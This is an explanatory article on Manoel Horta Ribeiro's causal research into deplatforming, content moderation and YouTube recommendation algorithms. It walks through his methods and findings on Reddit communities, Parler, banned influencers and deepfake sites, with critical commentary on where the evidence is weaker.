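# Manoel Horta Ribeiro on deplatforming and platform governance

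## Who Horta Ribeiro is and what he counts as evidence

Manoel Horta Ribeiro is a computer scientist at Princeton University who measures what happens when online platforms ban people, delete posts or change what they recommend. He holds that platforms and lawmakers should base their rules on causal evidence, meaning measurements of what a rule changed compared with what would have happened without it. His studies with colleagues suggest that bans have mixed effects, which depend on the target and the outcome measured. They also suggest that YouTube's recommendation algorithms explain less radicalization than many critics believe.

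He studied computer science at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Brazil, then moved in 2019 to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where Robert West supervised his doctorate. His curriculum vitae also lists work at Facebook (later Meta), Reddit and Microsoft during the doctorate, and an EPFL distinction for his thesis, which he completed in 2024. He became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2025. He sits on the steering committee of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), according to his CITP profile, *Manoel Horta Ribeiro*.

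Horta Ribeiro gives the fullest account of his views in his thesis, *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (2024), which frames six studies with an introduction and a conclusion. His *Research Statement*, an undated document of a few pages, makes much the same case in the first person, so the argument for causal evidence is his own. He shares credit for the findings of the six studies with his co-authors.

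Horta Ribeiro uses "content moderation" to mean the rules and actions by which a platform decides what and whom to allow. He takes his formal definition from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who defines moderation as the mechanisms that "structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". Deplatforming is a drastic form of moderation in which an online service bans a person, a community or a whole website, temporarily or permanently. Horta Ribeiro has studied the deplatforming of two Reddit communities, the social network Parler and 101 influencers. The other half of the thesis covers the moderation of posts, including the automatic deletion of comments on Facebook, the approval of posts in Facebook groups before other members see them, and a Reddit tool that checks a draft against a community's rules while the user is writing.

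### The argument for causal evidence

Horta Ribeiro's argument starts from the claim that platforms' design choices, policies and algorithms shape what people do on them. Platforms are not "immovable rocks", he writes in the thesis. A company chooses what to recommend, what can earn money and what to permit, and it could choose differently.

Whether a particular rule helps is then a "what if" question. Suppose a platform bans a forum and hostile posts fall by a fifth over the next month. The ban may have caused the fall, or people may have argued less because an election ended. The ban's causal effect is the difference between how that month went and how it would have gone without the ban. Nobody can observe the second, so the fall alone doesn't show that the ban worked.

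A researcher can count hostile posts, map who follows whom and trace where users went after a ban, and still not know what effect the ban had. Horta Ribeiro says that descriptive work cannot answer such questions "alone". It is still useful for finding the problems that are worth testing.

His next premise is that platform policy now rests largely on anecdote and description. In his thesis, he argues that social media curation, compared with healthcare or labor policy, relies heavily on evidence that describes problems without offering solutions. He attributes this to companies' opaque practices, researchers' frequent lack of data, and platforms changing so fast that findings become outdated.

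This is the least secure of the premises. Horta Ribeiro does not measure how much evidence supports platform rules, and he acknowledges in his research statement that companies like Meta and Google have long studied questions such as when to delete a comment. Yet he writes in his thesis that even the platforms are ill-informed about the impact of moderation. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the companies publish little of what they find. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about the evidence available to lawmakers and the public.

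He concludes from these premises that platforms should test the causal effects of their rules, and keep testing them. The thesis opens with a passage from the psychologist Donald Campbell about an "experimenting society", which tries solutions to recurrent problems, evaluates them hard-headedly and moves on when they fail.

He focuses on moderation for the same reason and calls the choice pragmatic. When Amazon stops hosting Parler, everyone knows the date, and a researcher can compare the periods before and after it. But YouTube may roll out a new recommendation algorithm over a year, to some users before others and without an announcement, so outsiders cannot tell who received the new version.

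Horta Ribeiro does not claim that causal evidence settles what a platform ought to do. He names trade-offs as a central theme of all six studies. Moderation has to balance free speech against community standards. It may improve behavior on one platform while creating isolated, toxic communities elsewhere, and it may reduce participation along with rule-breaking. Researchers can measure these effects, but the measurements don't determine how to weigh one against another. In the chapter on banned Reddit communities, he and his six co-authors say they cannot tell whether a 50% drop in posting is worth having if each user becomes 10% more toxic. Multiplying the two gives 45% less toxicity in total, but harm may not fall in proportion if a smaller and angrier group is more likely to act on what it says.

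### How he estimates what a rule changed

He uses randomized experiments, the cleanest test, where he can. To test the Reddit tool, he and his colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to see it or not. He does not treat randomization as a guarantee, and he devoted a lecture in *Experiments* (Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the slides for a Princeton course, to what can go wrong in an experiment.

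Researchers can seldom run randomized experiments on bans and deletions. Platforms do not choose which communities to ban at random. Horta Ribeiro points out that randomly choosing which harmful comments to delete would mean knowingly leaving some of the harm in place and experimenting on people without their consent. He therefore looks for situations in which ordinary events have produced something close to an experiment, mostly using two methods.

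Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an unaffected comparison group from the change in the affected group. In a hypothetical example, a fringe platform (a smaller site with looser rules) goes offline, and a researcher wants to know whether its users turn to other fringe platforms. She compares them with people who never used the site, tracking the share of days on which each group visits the other fringe platforms.

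| Invented figures | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 40% of days | 45% of days | +5 points |
| Comparison group | 30% of days | 28% of days | −2 points |

The estimated effect is 5 − (−2) = +7 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the affected group would have reported a rise of 5 points. But activity in the comparison group fell by 2 points, which indicates that activity was falling for other reasons. The affected group should therefore have fallen from 40% to 38% without the ban, but it rose to 45%. The two groups did not need to start at the same level.

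In the study of Parler, Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors write this as an equation:

Y = γP + λT + δPT + ε

Y is a user's activity on a given day. P equals 1 on days after the ban and 0 before it, T equals 1 for users in the affected group and 0 for the others, and ε is everything else. In the invented figures, the base level is 30, λ = 10 (the standing gap between the groups), γ = −2 (the change both groups share) and δ = 7, so the affected group's activity after the ban is 30 + 10 − 2 + 7 = 45. The coefficient δ is the causal effect if one assumption holds.

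That assumption, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. It can fail because the event that provoked the ban may also have stirred up the affected group more than the other one. If the affected group's activity would have risen by 3 points anyway, the true effect in the example is +2, and the estimate of +7 is far too high. It can also fail because platforms often ban an influencer in the middle of a scandal, when public interest is at a peak and would soon have dropped anyway. And the ban can change the comparison group itself, for instance if newcomers from the closed site make the remaining sites livelier for the people who were already there.

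Researchers can make the assumption more believable by checking that the two groups moved together before the ban, matching people on age, income or past activity, and running the same calculation on an outcome the ban should not have affected. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors did all of this for Parler. These steps cannot prove the assumption, because it concerns what would have happened without the ban.

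Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that triggers an action. Facebook's classifiers score each comment on how likely it is to break a rule, and the system deletes comments that score above a set threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same, so a sudden jump there in what the commenters do next can be attributed to the deletion. In a study of 412 million comments, Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and West found that users whose comments Facebook had deleted went on to break fewer rules. They also posted less, but that effect wore off.

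In the Facebook study, passing the threshold raises the chance of deletion but doesn't make it certain, so the researchers divided the jump in later behavior by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, again with invented numbers, if crossing the line raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and people whose comments fall just above it commit 0.05 fewer violations each in the following week, then a deletion prevents 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations. The researchers also checked for differences in behavior before the comments appeared, where there should have been none, and found none that were statistically significant.

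The method is credible, but it measures only the effect of deleting borderline comments, and the worst threats on the platform are far above the cutoff. The cutoff can also be a date, as in his study of the two Reddit communities, but then anything else that happened around that date can affect the result.

### Whether an estimate carries over

The main objection to this program is that an estimate from one platform at one moment may not hold for other platforms or times. Facebook's thresholds are specific to Facebook, and Parler went offline at an unusual time, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Horta Ribeiro concedes this in the conclusion of his thesis, where he writes that his studies "do not estimate causal effects that generalize across time and platforms".

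In his own studies, effects varied widely even within a single company. On Facebook, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 comments or fewer, but the researchers could not detect an effect in longer threads. The Reddit tool raised the number of posts that survived moderation by 5.8% on average, but estimates for individual communities ranged from clearly negative to strongly positive. Part of that spread is noise, since many of the 33 communities supplied few users. Still, a moderator who knew only the average could predict little about her own forum.

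His first answer is that platforms should continuously evaluate their interventions as the environment changes. He gives the spread of large language models (AI systems trained on text that can write and converse) as a reason, and leaves open whether his findings hold now that these systems are widely used. His second answer is to combine individual estimates into guidelines and best practices. He cites his co-author, the sociologist Duncan Watts, who said he had spent 20 years throwing papers over a wall for someone else to apply, then realized there was nobody on the other side.

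Continuous evaluation suits some rules much better than others. Facebook deletes comments constantly, so it can measure the effect repeatedly. Major fringe networks are rarely shut down, and the politics differ each time, so there is little to repeat. Decisions about bans of that size would have to rely mostly on the guidelines. Those require comparable estimates, but the thesis alone measures daily visits in one chapter, toxic language in another and Google searches in a third.

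Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give a wider account of the difficulty in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. Horta Ribeiro is not a co-author, but one of them, Arvind Narayanan, sat on his thesis jury and belongs to the same Princeton center. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that research on the effects of social media remains inconclusive after so many studies because users influence one another, so effects on individuals do not simply add up to effects on society. In one American experiment, a Facebook message about voting produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed most of the result.

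They also argue that effects may not reverse. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching people to the algorithmic feed had a political effect, but switching others away from it had none. If years on a forum have changed its members' views, closing it may do little to change them back, so a study that found only a small effect from the ban would not show that the forum had been harmless.

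Bak-Coleman and colleagues mainly criticize randomized experiments on individuals, but designs like Horta Ribeiro's have the same problem whenever the ban also affects the comparison group. Like him, they want researchers to test specific, feasible interventions instead of asking whether social media is harmful overall, to keep evaluating those interventions, and to agree on common outcome measures. They would go further than he does in combining experiments with observation and theory, and they don't regard any single method as a gold standard.

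They disagree with him most clearly on whether causal evidence has to come first. They argue that legal and moral grounds may be enough to justify an intervention, and that waiting for better evidence carries its own risks. Horta Ribeiro's argument is strongest where a rule is justified by its results, as when a platform closes a forum to reduce hostility. It applies much less to a platform that removes content because the law forbids it.

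## What bans do to reach, migration and hostility

Whether deplatforming works depends on which outcome is measured. A ban may change how many people a person or community reaches, how active the remaining followers are, how hostile they become, and what they bring back to the platform that banned them. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors have examined all of these outcomes, mostly in separate studies.

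### How many people still pay attention

The clearest losses from bans are in reach. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two Reddit communities to the websites their leaders set up for them. One was r/The_Donald, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum of "involuntary celibates", men who believe that their looks doom them to rejection. Reddit banned it in November 2017. For each community, the researchers compared trends over 120 days on Reddit and 120 days on the new site, using a total of over 6 million posts by more than 138,000 users. They left out the 15 days on either side of Reddit's intervention, when people were registering new accounts.

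By those trend lines, daily active users fell from about 7,600 to 2,800 for The_Donald and from about 960 to 180 for Incels. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The_Donald gained about 78 fewer newcomers a day, a drop of 30%, and Incels gained 215 fewer. The drop for Incels is larger than its earlier average because the forum had been growing quickly up to the ban.

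The authors attribute the losses to Reddit's reach, since people browsing Reddit can stumble on a forum there but have to go looking for a separate website. They advise banning communities early, because a ban largely halts growth and a small community will leave a smaller successor. That is a reasonable inference from two cases, but they did not compare early bans with late ones.

They also counted only one destination per community. Some of the r/Incels audience may have moved to r/Braincels, an older Reddit forum that became popular after the ban, so the losses at the new website probably overstate the movement's total losses.

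Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* by measuring online attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which reflect interest in a person wherever that person now posts. They collected 165 bans that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter imposed on 101 people, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, between 2016 and 2021.

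Their difference-in-differences analysis compares banned people with people whom platforms banned later. Someone banned in 2018, for example, might be compared with someone who wasn't banned until 2020. The authors preferred this to using people who were never banned, because they doubted that such people would be comparable. Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, it was 63% lower on Google than it would have been without the ban (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%).

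The authors call these estimates a lower bound. Bans tend to follow scandals, so the comparison captures the effects of both. If the scandal can only add attention, the ban alone must have reduced attention by more than the estimate shows. The authors also measure change from three months before the ban, to avoid starting from the peak of the scandal. But the lower-bound argument fails if scandals sometimes reduce attention later. A host who loses a radio show over the same remarks that led to the ban may lose attention partly for that reason, and the estimate would then overstate the ban's effect.

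Bans seem to reduce attention more for famous influencers than for lesser-known ones. The preprint's introduction calls the effect on the best-known third of influencers "roughly 60% lower", and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures*, took this to mean that bans affect famous people less. But the results and discussion sections describe the effect as stronger, and the numbers support this. The figure, −58.8% on Google, is the extra change in attention for the famous group on top of the change for everyone else. If a ban left a lesser-known influencer with half the searches he would otherwise have had, it would leave a famous one with about a fifth. The preprint also has an almost identical figure, −59.8%, for people banned over misinformation, and consistently describes it as a larger drop.

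In 2025, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues published a version with the same title and main estimates. They added that bans from several platforms reduce attention further.

In their policy advice, the researchers put the most emphasis on temporary bans, which reduced attention about as much as permanent ones did. They recommend that platforms consider temporary bans, partly because permanent ones are so controversial, and suggest that people who have been suspended once may behave better to avoid a harsher penalty. But the evidence that the two kinds of ban have similar effects is limited. Only 55 of the 165 bans were temporary, and the confidence interval for the difference on Google runs from −45% to +135%, so there could be a large difference that the researchers failed to find.

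### Where the committed users go

A community can lose most of its audience and still keep its core. On both new websites, the average user posted more per day than the average user had on Reddit, by about one post for The_Donald and seven for Incels. This might suggest that the bans had energized people.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for Incels. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit. Those from The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each in the four months before the move, against 37 for users in general. After moving, they typically posted a little over half as much as before, and those from Incels about 70% as much. So posting per user rose mainly because the casual members stayed behind.

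The heaviest posters cut back most, to around a quarter of their earlier activity. The authors take this as reassurance that the move did not "ignite" a dedicated core. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since people selected for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next.

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), by Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, found that users of two banned Reddit forums who moved to Voat, a now-defunct rival, were also generally less active there. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), another study of Voat, found that activity on the site did not always rise and fall with talk of migration, so posts about moving are a poor guide to how many people move.

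The effects differ when the platform taken down is already on the fringe. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, studied Parler, which Amazon stopped hosting on January 11, 2021, and which returned with another host on February 25. They used two Nielsen panels, one of 76,677 desktop users and one of 36,028 mobile users, whom the company pays to let it record what they do online. This let the researchers follow people across many sites and count those who only read.

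To estimate the causal effect of Parler's shutdown, Horta Ribeiro and his coauthors compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble or Telegram, but not on Parler. The shutdown cut the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on desktop and 17.6 on mobile. It raised the chance of visiting another fringe site by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 on mobile. The chance of visiting any fringe site, including Parler, did not change significantly.

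This is good evidence that Parler's users moved to other platforms. It is weaker evidence of what they did there, because the study counts a visit the same whether it lasts a minute or an evening, and the researchers did not look at what people posted. With 996 people in the sample, "no significant decrease" is also compatible with a modest decrease. The researchers advise acting against several fringe platforms at once, or before a period of unrest instead of during it. Their results show why shutting down one platform alone was disappointing, but the study did not test either alternative.

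Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found something similar for sexual images of real people faked without their consent, increasingly with AI. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down after a service provider dropped it. The researchers tracked three other sites until the end of September. To predict what would have happened on each site without these events, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as its deepfake section before the vote.

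Activity exceeded the prediction on all three sites. 4chan's board for requesting sexual images received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. The researchers read 1,000 thread-opening posts there and classed 86% as requests for fakes. A site they call Website A, to avoid advertising it, gained 737 posts a week in its deepfake section. Website B gained 103 in its AI-generated section but showed no significant change in two related ones.

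The authors interpret this as displacement but accept that they cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown. Website A's rise began in mid-March, well before the vote and close to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for 11 days just before the vote, which makes its trend harder to interpret.

Displacement also seems too small to account for the increase. By the study's cited count, MrDeepfakes collected about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. Better image-generation tools could have increased activity in the deepfake sections without affecting the comparison sections. The study offers fairly convincing evidence that the law's passage and the shutdown did not suppress activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that the new activity came from MrDeepfakes. The researchers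 also found no sign that the sites were taking images down, so they measured the effect of the law's announcement more than that of its enforcement.

### How hostile the remaining group becomes

The Reddit study supports only part of the claim that bans radicalize people. Critics of deplatforming often make this claim, and the study is one source of the worry.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues scored posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They looked at posts that mentioned each group's usual targets, such as "leftists" for The_Donald or "feminism" for Incels. In The_Donald, the share of toxic posts rose by 0.9 percentage points after the move, a 42% increase over its earlier average. The share in Incels did not change significantly.

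Among The_Donald users whom the researchers could match across the two sites, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%, and hostile words became 8% more common. The overall rise in that community was therefore not due only to angrier people choosing to move. Matched Incels users also used about 10% more hostile words, but most other changes in that community were small or not significant.

How long the change lasted is less clear. After the initial jump, the toxic share across The_Donald as a whole fell by about 0.006 points per day, fast enough to undo most of the increase within four months. Among the matched users, it did not decline significantly.

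The researchers found more toxic language in only one of the two communities and did not measure beliefs, so "bans radicalize" overstates the result. They attribute the increase to the loss of Reddit's moderation. If so, people may simply have begun writing things that Reddit would not have tolerated. The group was also much smaller after the ban. If posts about its targets fell in proportion to posts overall, the number of toxic ones dropped by about a third, even though they made up a larger share.

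Work by other researchers does support the worry. In the influencer preprint, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite findings that people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab.

### What happens on the mainstream platform

When Reddit bans a community, its members keep their accounts, so some use both Reddit and the fringe site the community moves to. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these people bring behavior from the fringe site back to Reddit. It covers The_Donald, Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender people. The study matched 1,478 people who posted in both places with similar members who posted only on Reddit, and followed both groups for 18 weeks before and after each ban.

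Toxicity on Reddit rose in both groups, but more among people who also used the fringe site. The extra increase was 23% for The_Donald, 41% for GenderCritical and 20% for Incels. Among The_Donald's users, the gap kept widening by about 2% a week. The researchers found no such widening among Incels users, perhaps because they could gather on Reddit in r/Braincels. GenderCritical users did not spend a growing share of their time in similar forums, probably because Reddit had banned about 2,000 forums at once and few similar ones were left.

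The main weakness is that users chose for themselves whether to join a fringe site. The researchers matched users on past behavior and controlled for stable traits such as political outlook. But someone who grew angrier in the weeks after the ban might have joined the new site and become ruder on Reddit because of that anger, without the site causing the rudeness. The timing somewhat supports spillover, since most of the users who joined first posted on the fringe site between weeks 8 and 12, about when the gap began to grow faster.

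Russo and colleagues conclude that community bans are "no silver bullets". They suggest that Reddit could also make the posts of a banned community's members less visible, to discourage them from using both sites.

By contrast, a study in *Nature* of more than 500,000 Twitter users found that misinformation fell when the platform banned about 70,000 accounts. Part of the fall came from users who kept their accounts but could no longer repost the banned ones (reported in Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*).

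Horta Ribeiro said the *Nature* study was methodologically strong but gave an "important yet incomplete picture", because more misinformation on other platforms might have made up for the reduction on Twitter. The study did not measure this, and he did not say it had happened. His own results allow for either outcome. Parler's users replaced one fringe site with others, but the two Reddit communities shrank even after counting the sites they moved to.

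Bans can also lead a few people to leave fringe movements. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025), Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, again including Horta Ribeiro, studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a set of anti-feminist movements that includes the incels. After Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, activity on the recovery forum was 88% higher than expected. After it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who renounce relationships with women, activity was 65% higher. Quarantines, in which Reddit hides a forum from search and puts a warning in front of it, had no clear effect.

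The newcomers do not seem to have come to cause trouble. In a manual review of 200 comments by new and migrating users, 94% neither promoted manosphere views nor attacked the forum.

In absolute terms, though, the movement was tiny. The researchers attribute 46 additional users to the first ban and 21 to the second, from forums with tens of thousands of users each. They reasonably call this a lower bound, since it leaves out people who only read the recovery forum, changed their usernames or quietly drifted away. But posting in a recovery forum is not the same as changing one's mind, and the researchers say they do not know whether these users later went back. Their description of moderation as a "deradicalization catalyst" is therefore generous. They suggest that a platform about to ban a community could point its members toward a place like r/exredpill, which is a modest step and easy to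 try.

### Spontaneous and deliberate attention

Attention to banned influencers fell by about half in one study, while Parler's users just went elsewhere in the other. To reconcile these seemingly contradictory results, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture in the influencer preprint that bans mainly reduce "spontaneous" attention and affect deliberate attention much less. Many people who saw Alex Jones on Twitter had not gone looking for him, whereas those who followed him on Parler had.

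Several other findings fit this pattern. The Reddit communities lost newcomers and casual members, while the most committed users were the most likely to move. Requests for fake images on 4chan did not fall, and the people making them were looking for the images deliberately. Famous influencers, who presumably have the most casual viewers, lost proportionally more attention.

But committed users of the Reddit communities also posted less after they moved, so bans can reduce deliberate activity too. The two studies also differ in time span as well as audience, since the Parler shutdown lasted just over six weeks, whereas the influencer estimates are for a year after the ban. Attention to influencers rose at first, so a study that stopped after six weeks would have shown a much smaller decline. None of these studies tests the conjecture properly, which would require separating an influencer's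 regular followers from people who merely came across him and tracking both groups after the same ban.

Google searches are also a limited measure of attention. People often search for a name out of idle curiosity, while a follower who already knows where a banned influencer now posts has no need to search. Searches could therefore fall by 63% even if the loyal audience stayed nearly intact. The fall also doesn't show whether anyone changed their beliefs or whether the influencer did less harm.

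The data also end in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter and began letting banned accounts back. Some bans that the researchers labeled permanent may since have turned out to be temporary, and the data don't measure how much attention people regain when they return.

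## Whether recommendation algorithms radicalize users

Critics of YouTube often make the rabbit-hole claim: its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which videos to show next, leads ordinary users step by step to extreme content. Four things have to be true for the claim to hold:

1. The recommender offers users more extreme videos than they have been watching.
2. Users watch what it offers.
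3. They would watch less extreme videos without it.
4. Watching these videos changes their views.

Horta Ribeiro has measured what YouTube recommends and what people watch, but not whether the videos change their views. He has grown more skeptical that recommendation algorithms radicalize users since his first study of the question in 2019.

### The 2019 audit

For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 330,925 videos and 72 million comments from 349 channels. They assigned 84 channels to the "alt-right", which promotes white supremacist ideas, and 112 to the "alt-lite", which disavows white supremacy but often flirts with it. They assigned another 85 to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects like race and IQ. The other 68 were popular media channels, included for comparison.

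The researchers could not see who watched the videos, so they followed the people who commented. Among those who commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, and whom the researchers could still track, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an alt-right video the next year, compared with roughly 5% of those who started on the media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

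This is good evidence that many people moved toward extreme channels, but it probably overstates how much their tastes changed. Someone can watch alt-right videos for years before commenting on one. Alt-right channels also published most of their videos from 2016 on, so early fans of the milder channels had little to move to until then. And the researchers did not follow anyone who started with alt-right channels, so they could not measure how many people moved the other way.

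The evidence about the algorithm is much weaker. Between May and July 2019, the researchers recorded more than 2 million recommendations and simulated a user who clicks on five of them at random. When the user started from an alt-lite channel, they came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following YouTube's channel recommendations, and about once in 2,000 by following its video recommendations.

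These recommendations were for someone who wasn't logged in, whereas YouTube tailors its suggestions to each user. Most early studies had the same limitation, according to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors wrote that they could not make "bold claims" about whether recommendations steer users to extreme content. They claimed "strong evidence for radicalization among YouTube users", but that evidence concerns which content users moved to, and the researchers said they had little insight into why.

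The New York Times, MIT Technology Review, NBC News and more than a dozen other outlets covered the paper, according to the publication list of his research group at Princeton. The press was already debating whether YouTube's algorithm radicalized users. In 2018 the Times had run an opinion piece titled "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", a stronger claim than the paper made.

### The amplification paradox

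By 2022, two kinds of research on YouTube seemed to contradict each other. In audits, bots that automatically followed recommendations were led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But researchers who tracked real people found little sign that the algorithm was responsible for their viewing of radical content. One such team found that people's taste for radical content on YouTube closely matched their taste elsewhere on the web, according to CSSLab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans. Most views of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group with high racial and gender resentment, who subscribed to the channels or followed links to them, according to Dartmouth's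 *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023).

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how an algorithm can favor extreme content without driving people to watch it. The simulation has 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each video has a utility for each user, meaning how much that user would value it. Far-right videos have high utility for a few users and almost none for the rest.

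The simulated recommender has no information about politics. It finds the 10 users whose viewing is most similar to user i's, and scores each video j by how many of them watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches:

score(i, j) = Σₖ sim(i, k) · s(k, j) / Σₖ sim(i, k)

Here sim(i, k) is the similarity between users i and k, and s(k, j) is 1 if user k watched video j and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are only three neighbors, with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. A video that only the first two watched would score (0.8 + 0.6) / 2.0 = 0.7.

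In each round, the recommender offers 20 videos and the user picks one. When users picked at random, as bots do in an audit, the share of far-left and far-right recommendations rose whatever video they started with. For users who started with a far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. Even this increase was modest, since far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalog.

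When users instead tended to pick videos with high utility for them, the drift disappeared. Users who started in the center rarely saw extreme videos and rarely chose them. The researchers compared what people watched with what they would have picked from the whole catalog without a recommender. If left-wing videos would have made up 25% of a user's choices but made up 50% of what the user watched, the recommender amplified that topic. By this standard, the recommender reduced the viewing of extreme videos on average.

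An audit can accurately show where blind clicking leads and still be misleading about real users, who mostly skip videos that don't interest them. This explanation depends on how niche the content is, not how extreme, so it could also apply to videos about Japanese carpentry.

The researchers call the model something like an "existence proof" that a simple mechanism could produce both findings. They tried only one set of parameters and fixed each user's preferences in advance. Simulated users cannot acquire a taste for extremism, so the model cannot test whether recommendations create one.

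Later data fit parts of the explanation. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, mapped 154,311 recommendation links on YouTube and found that networks of conspiracy videos were small and sparse. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several algorithms on real users' data and found that personalized ones recommended less material with content warnings than the users' histories contained. But those warnings covered things like gore and pornography, so the finding may not apply to political extremism.

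### Bots that replay real viewing histories

To find out what YouTube itself does, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built bots that copied real people. Horta Ribeiro was one of the authors. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. The experiment had four steps for each history:

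1. Four bots, logged in to YouTube, watch the same first 60 videos, so that the recommender has the same information about each.
2. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person watched.
3. The other three let YouTube choose. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers subtract the partisanship of YouTube's choices from the partisanship of the person's choices.

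A positive difference means that the person chose videos that were more partisan than the ones YouTube recommended. The researchers scored each video by its channel, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Before adding the effect of the person's earlier viewing, the difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them would add about 0.05. The difference did not grow or shrink as the bots watched more, which is evidence against the idea that recommendations lead users step by step to more extreme videos.

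In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. After 30 to 40 of those videos, far-right videos no longer appeared in the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

In his research statement, Horta Ribeiro says that YouTube's recommender "drives people away from extreme content". This claim is stronger than the paper supports. The result is an average that comes mostly from people who already watched a lot of far-right content. For centrists the difference was small, with an effect size below 0.2 in the preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023). The bots also indicate only what YouTube would have shown someone who stopped choosing videos, whereas real users keep choosing and may pick the most extreme one offered.

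Some of the videos in the real histories were probably recommendations that people had clicked on, so the comparison also isn't with a YouTube that has no recommender. Horta Ribeiro acknowledges in the same statement that a platform without its recommender is an ill-defined comparison. It would be more accurate to say that YouTube's recommendations were, on average, less partisan than what heavy partisan viewers watched.

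He came closer to this on X, where he wrote that someone who followed the algorithm at random would "probably" consume less radical content than usual. Elizabeth Nolan Brown quoted the thread in *Reason*. The title of the Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, is a stronger claim than either, since the researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs.

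### Recruitment by other users

If recommendations don't explain why people join extreme communities, contact with members might. In *Stranger Danger!* (2023), Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West studied what happens when a member of r/Incels, r/GenderCritical or r/The_Donald replies to an outsider elsewhere on Reddit. They matched each outsider who received such a reply with one who didn't, but who had commented in the same forum that week and seemed equally likely to get one.

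A reply from an Incels member raised the recipient's chance of posting in r/Incels within eight weeks by 4.2 percentage points. The effect was 2.4 points for GenderCritical and 2.2 for The_Donald. The researchers repeated the analysis with forums about climate change, basketball and a video game, and found effects of at most 0.5 points, none statistically significant. Toxic replies from fringe members attracted more newcomers than civil ones, by 4 to 6 points.

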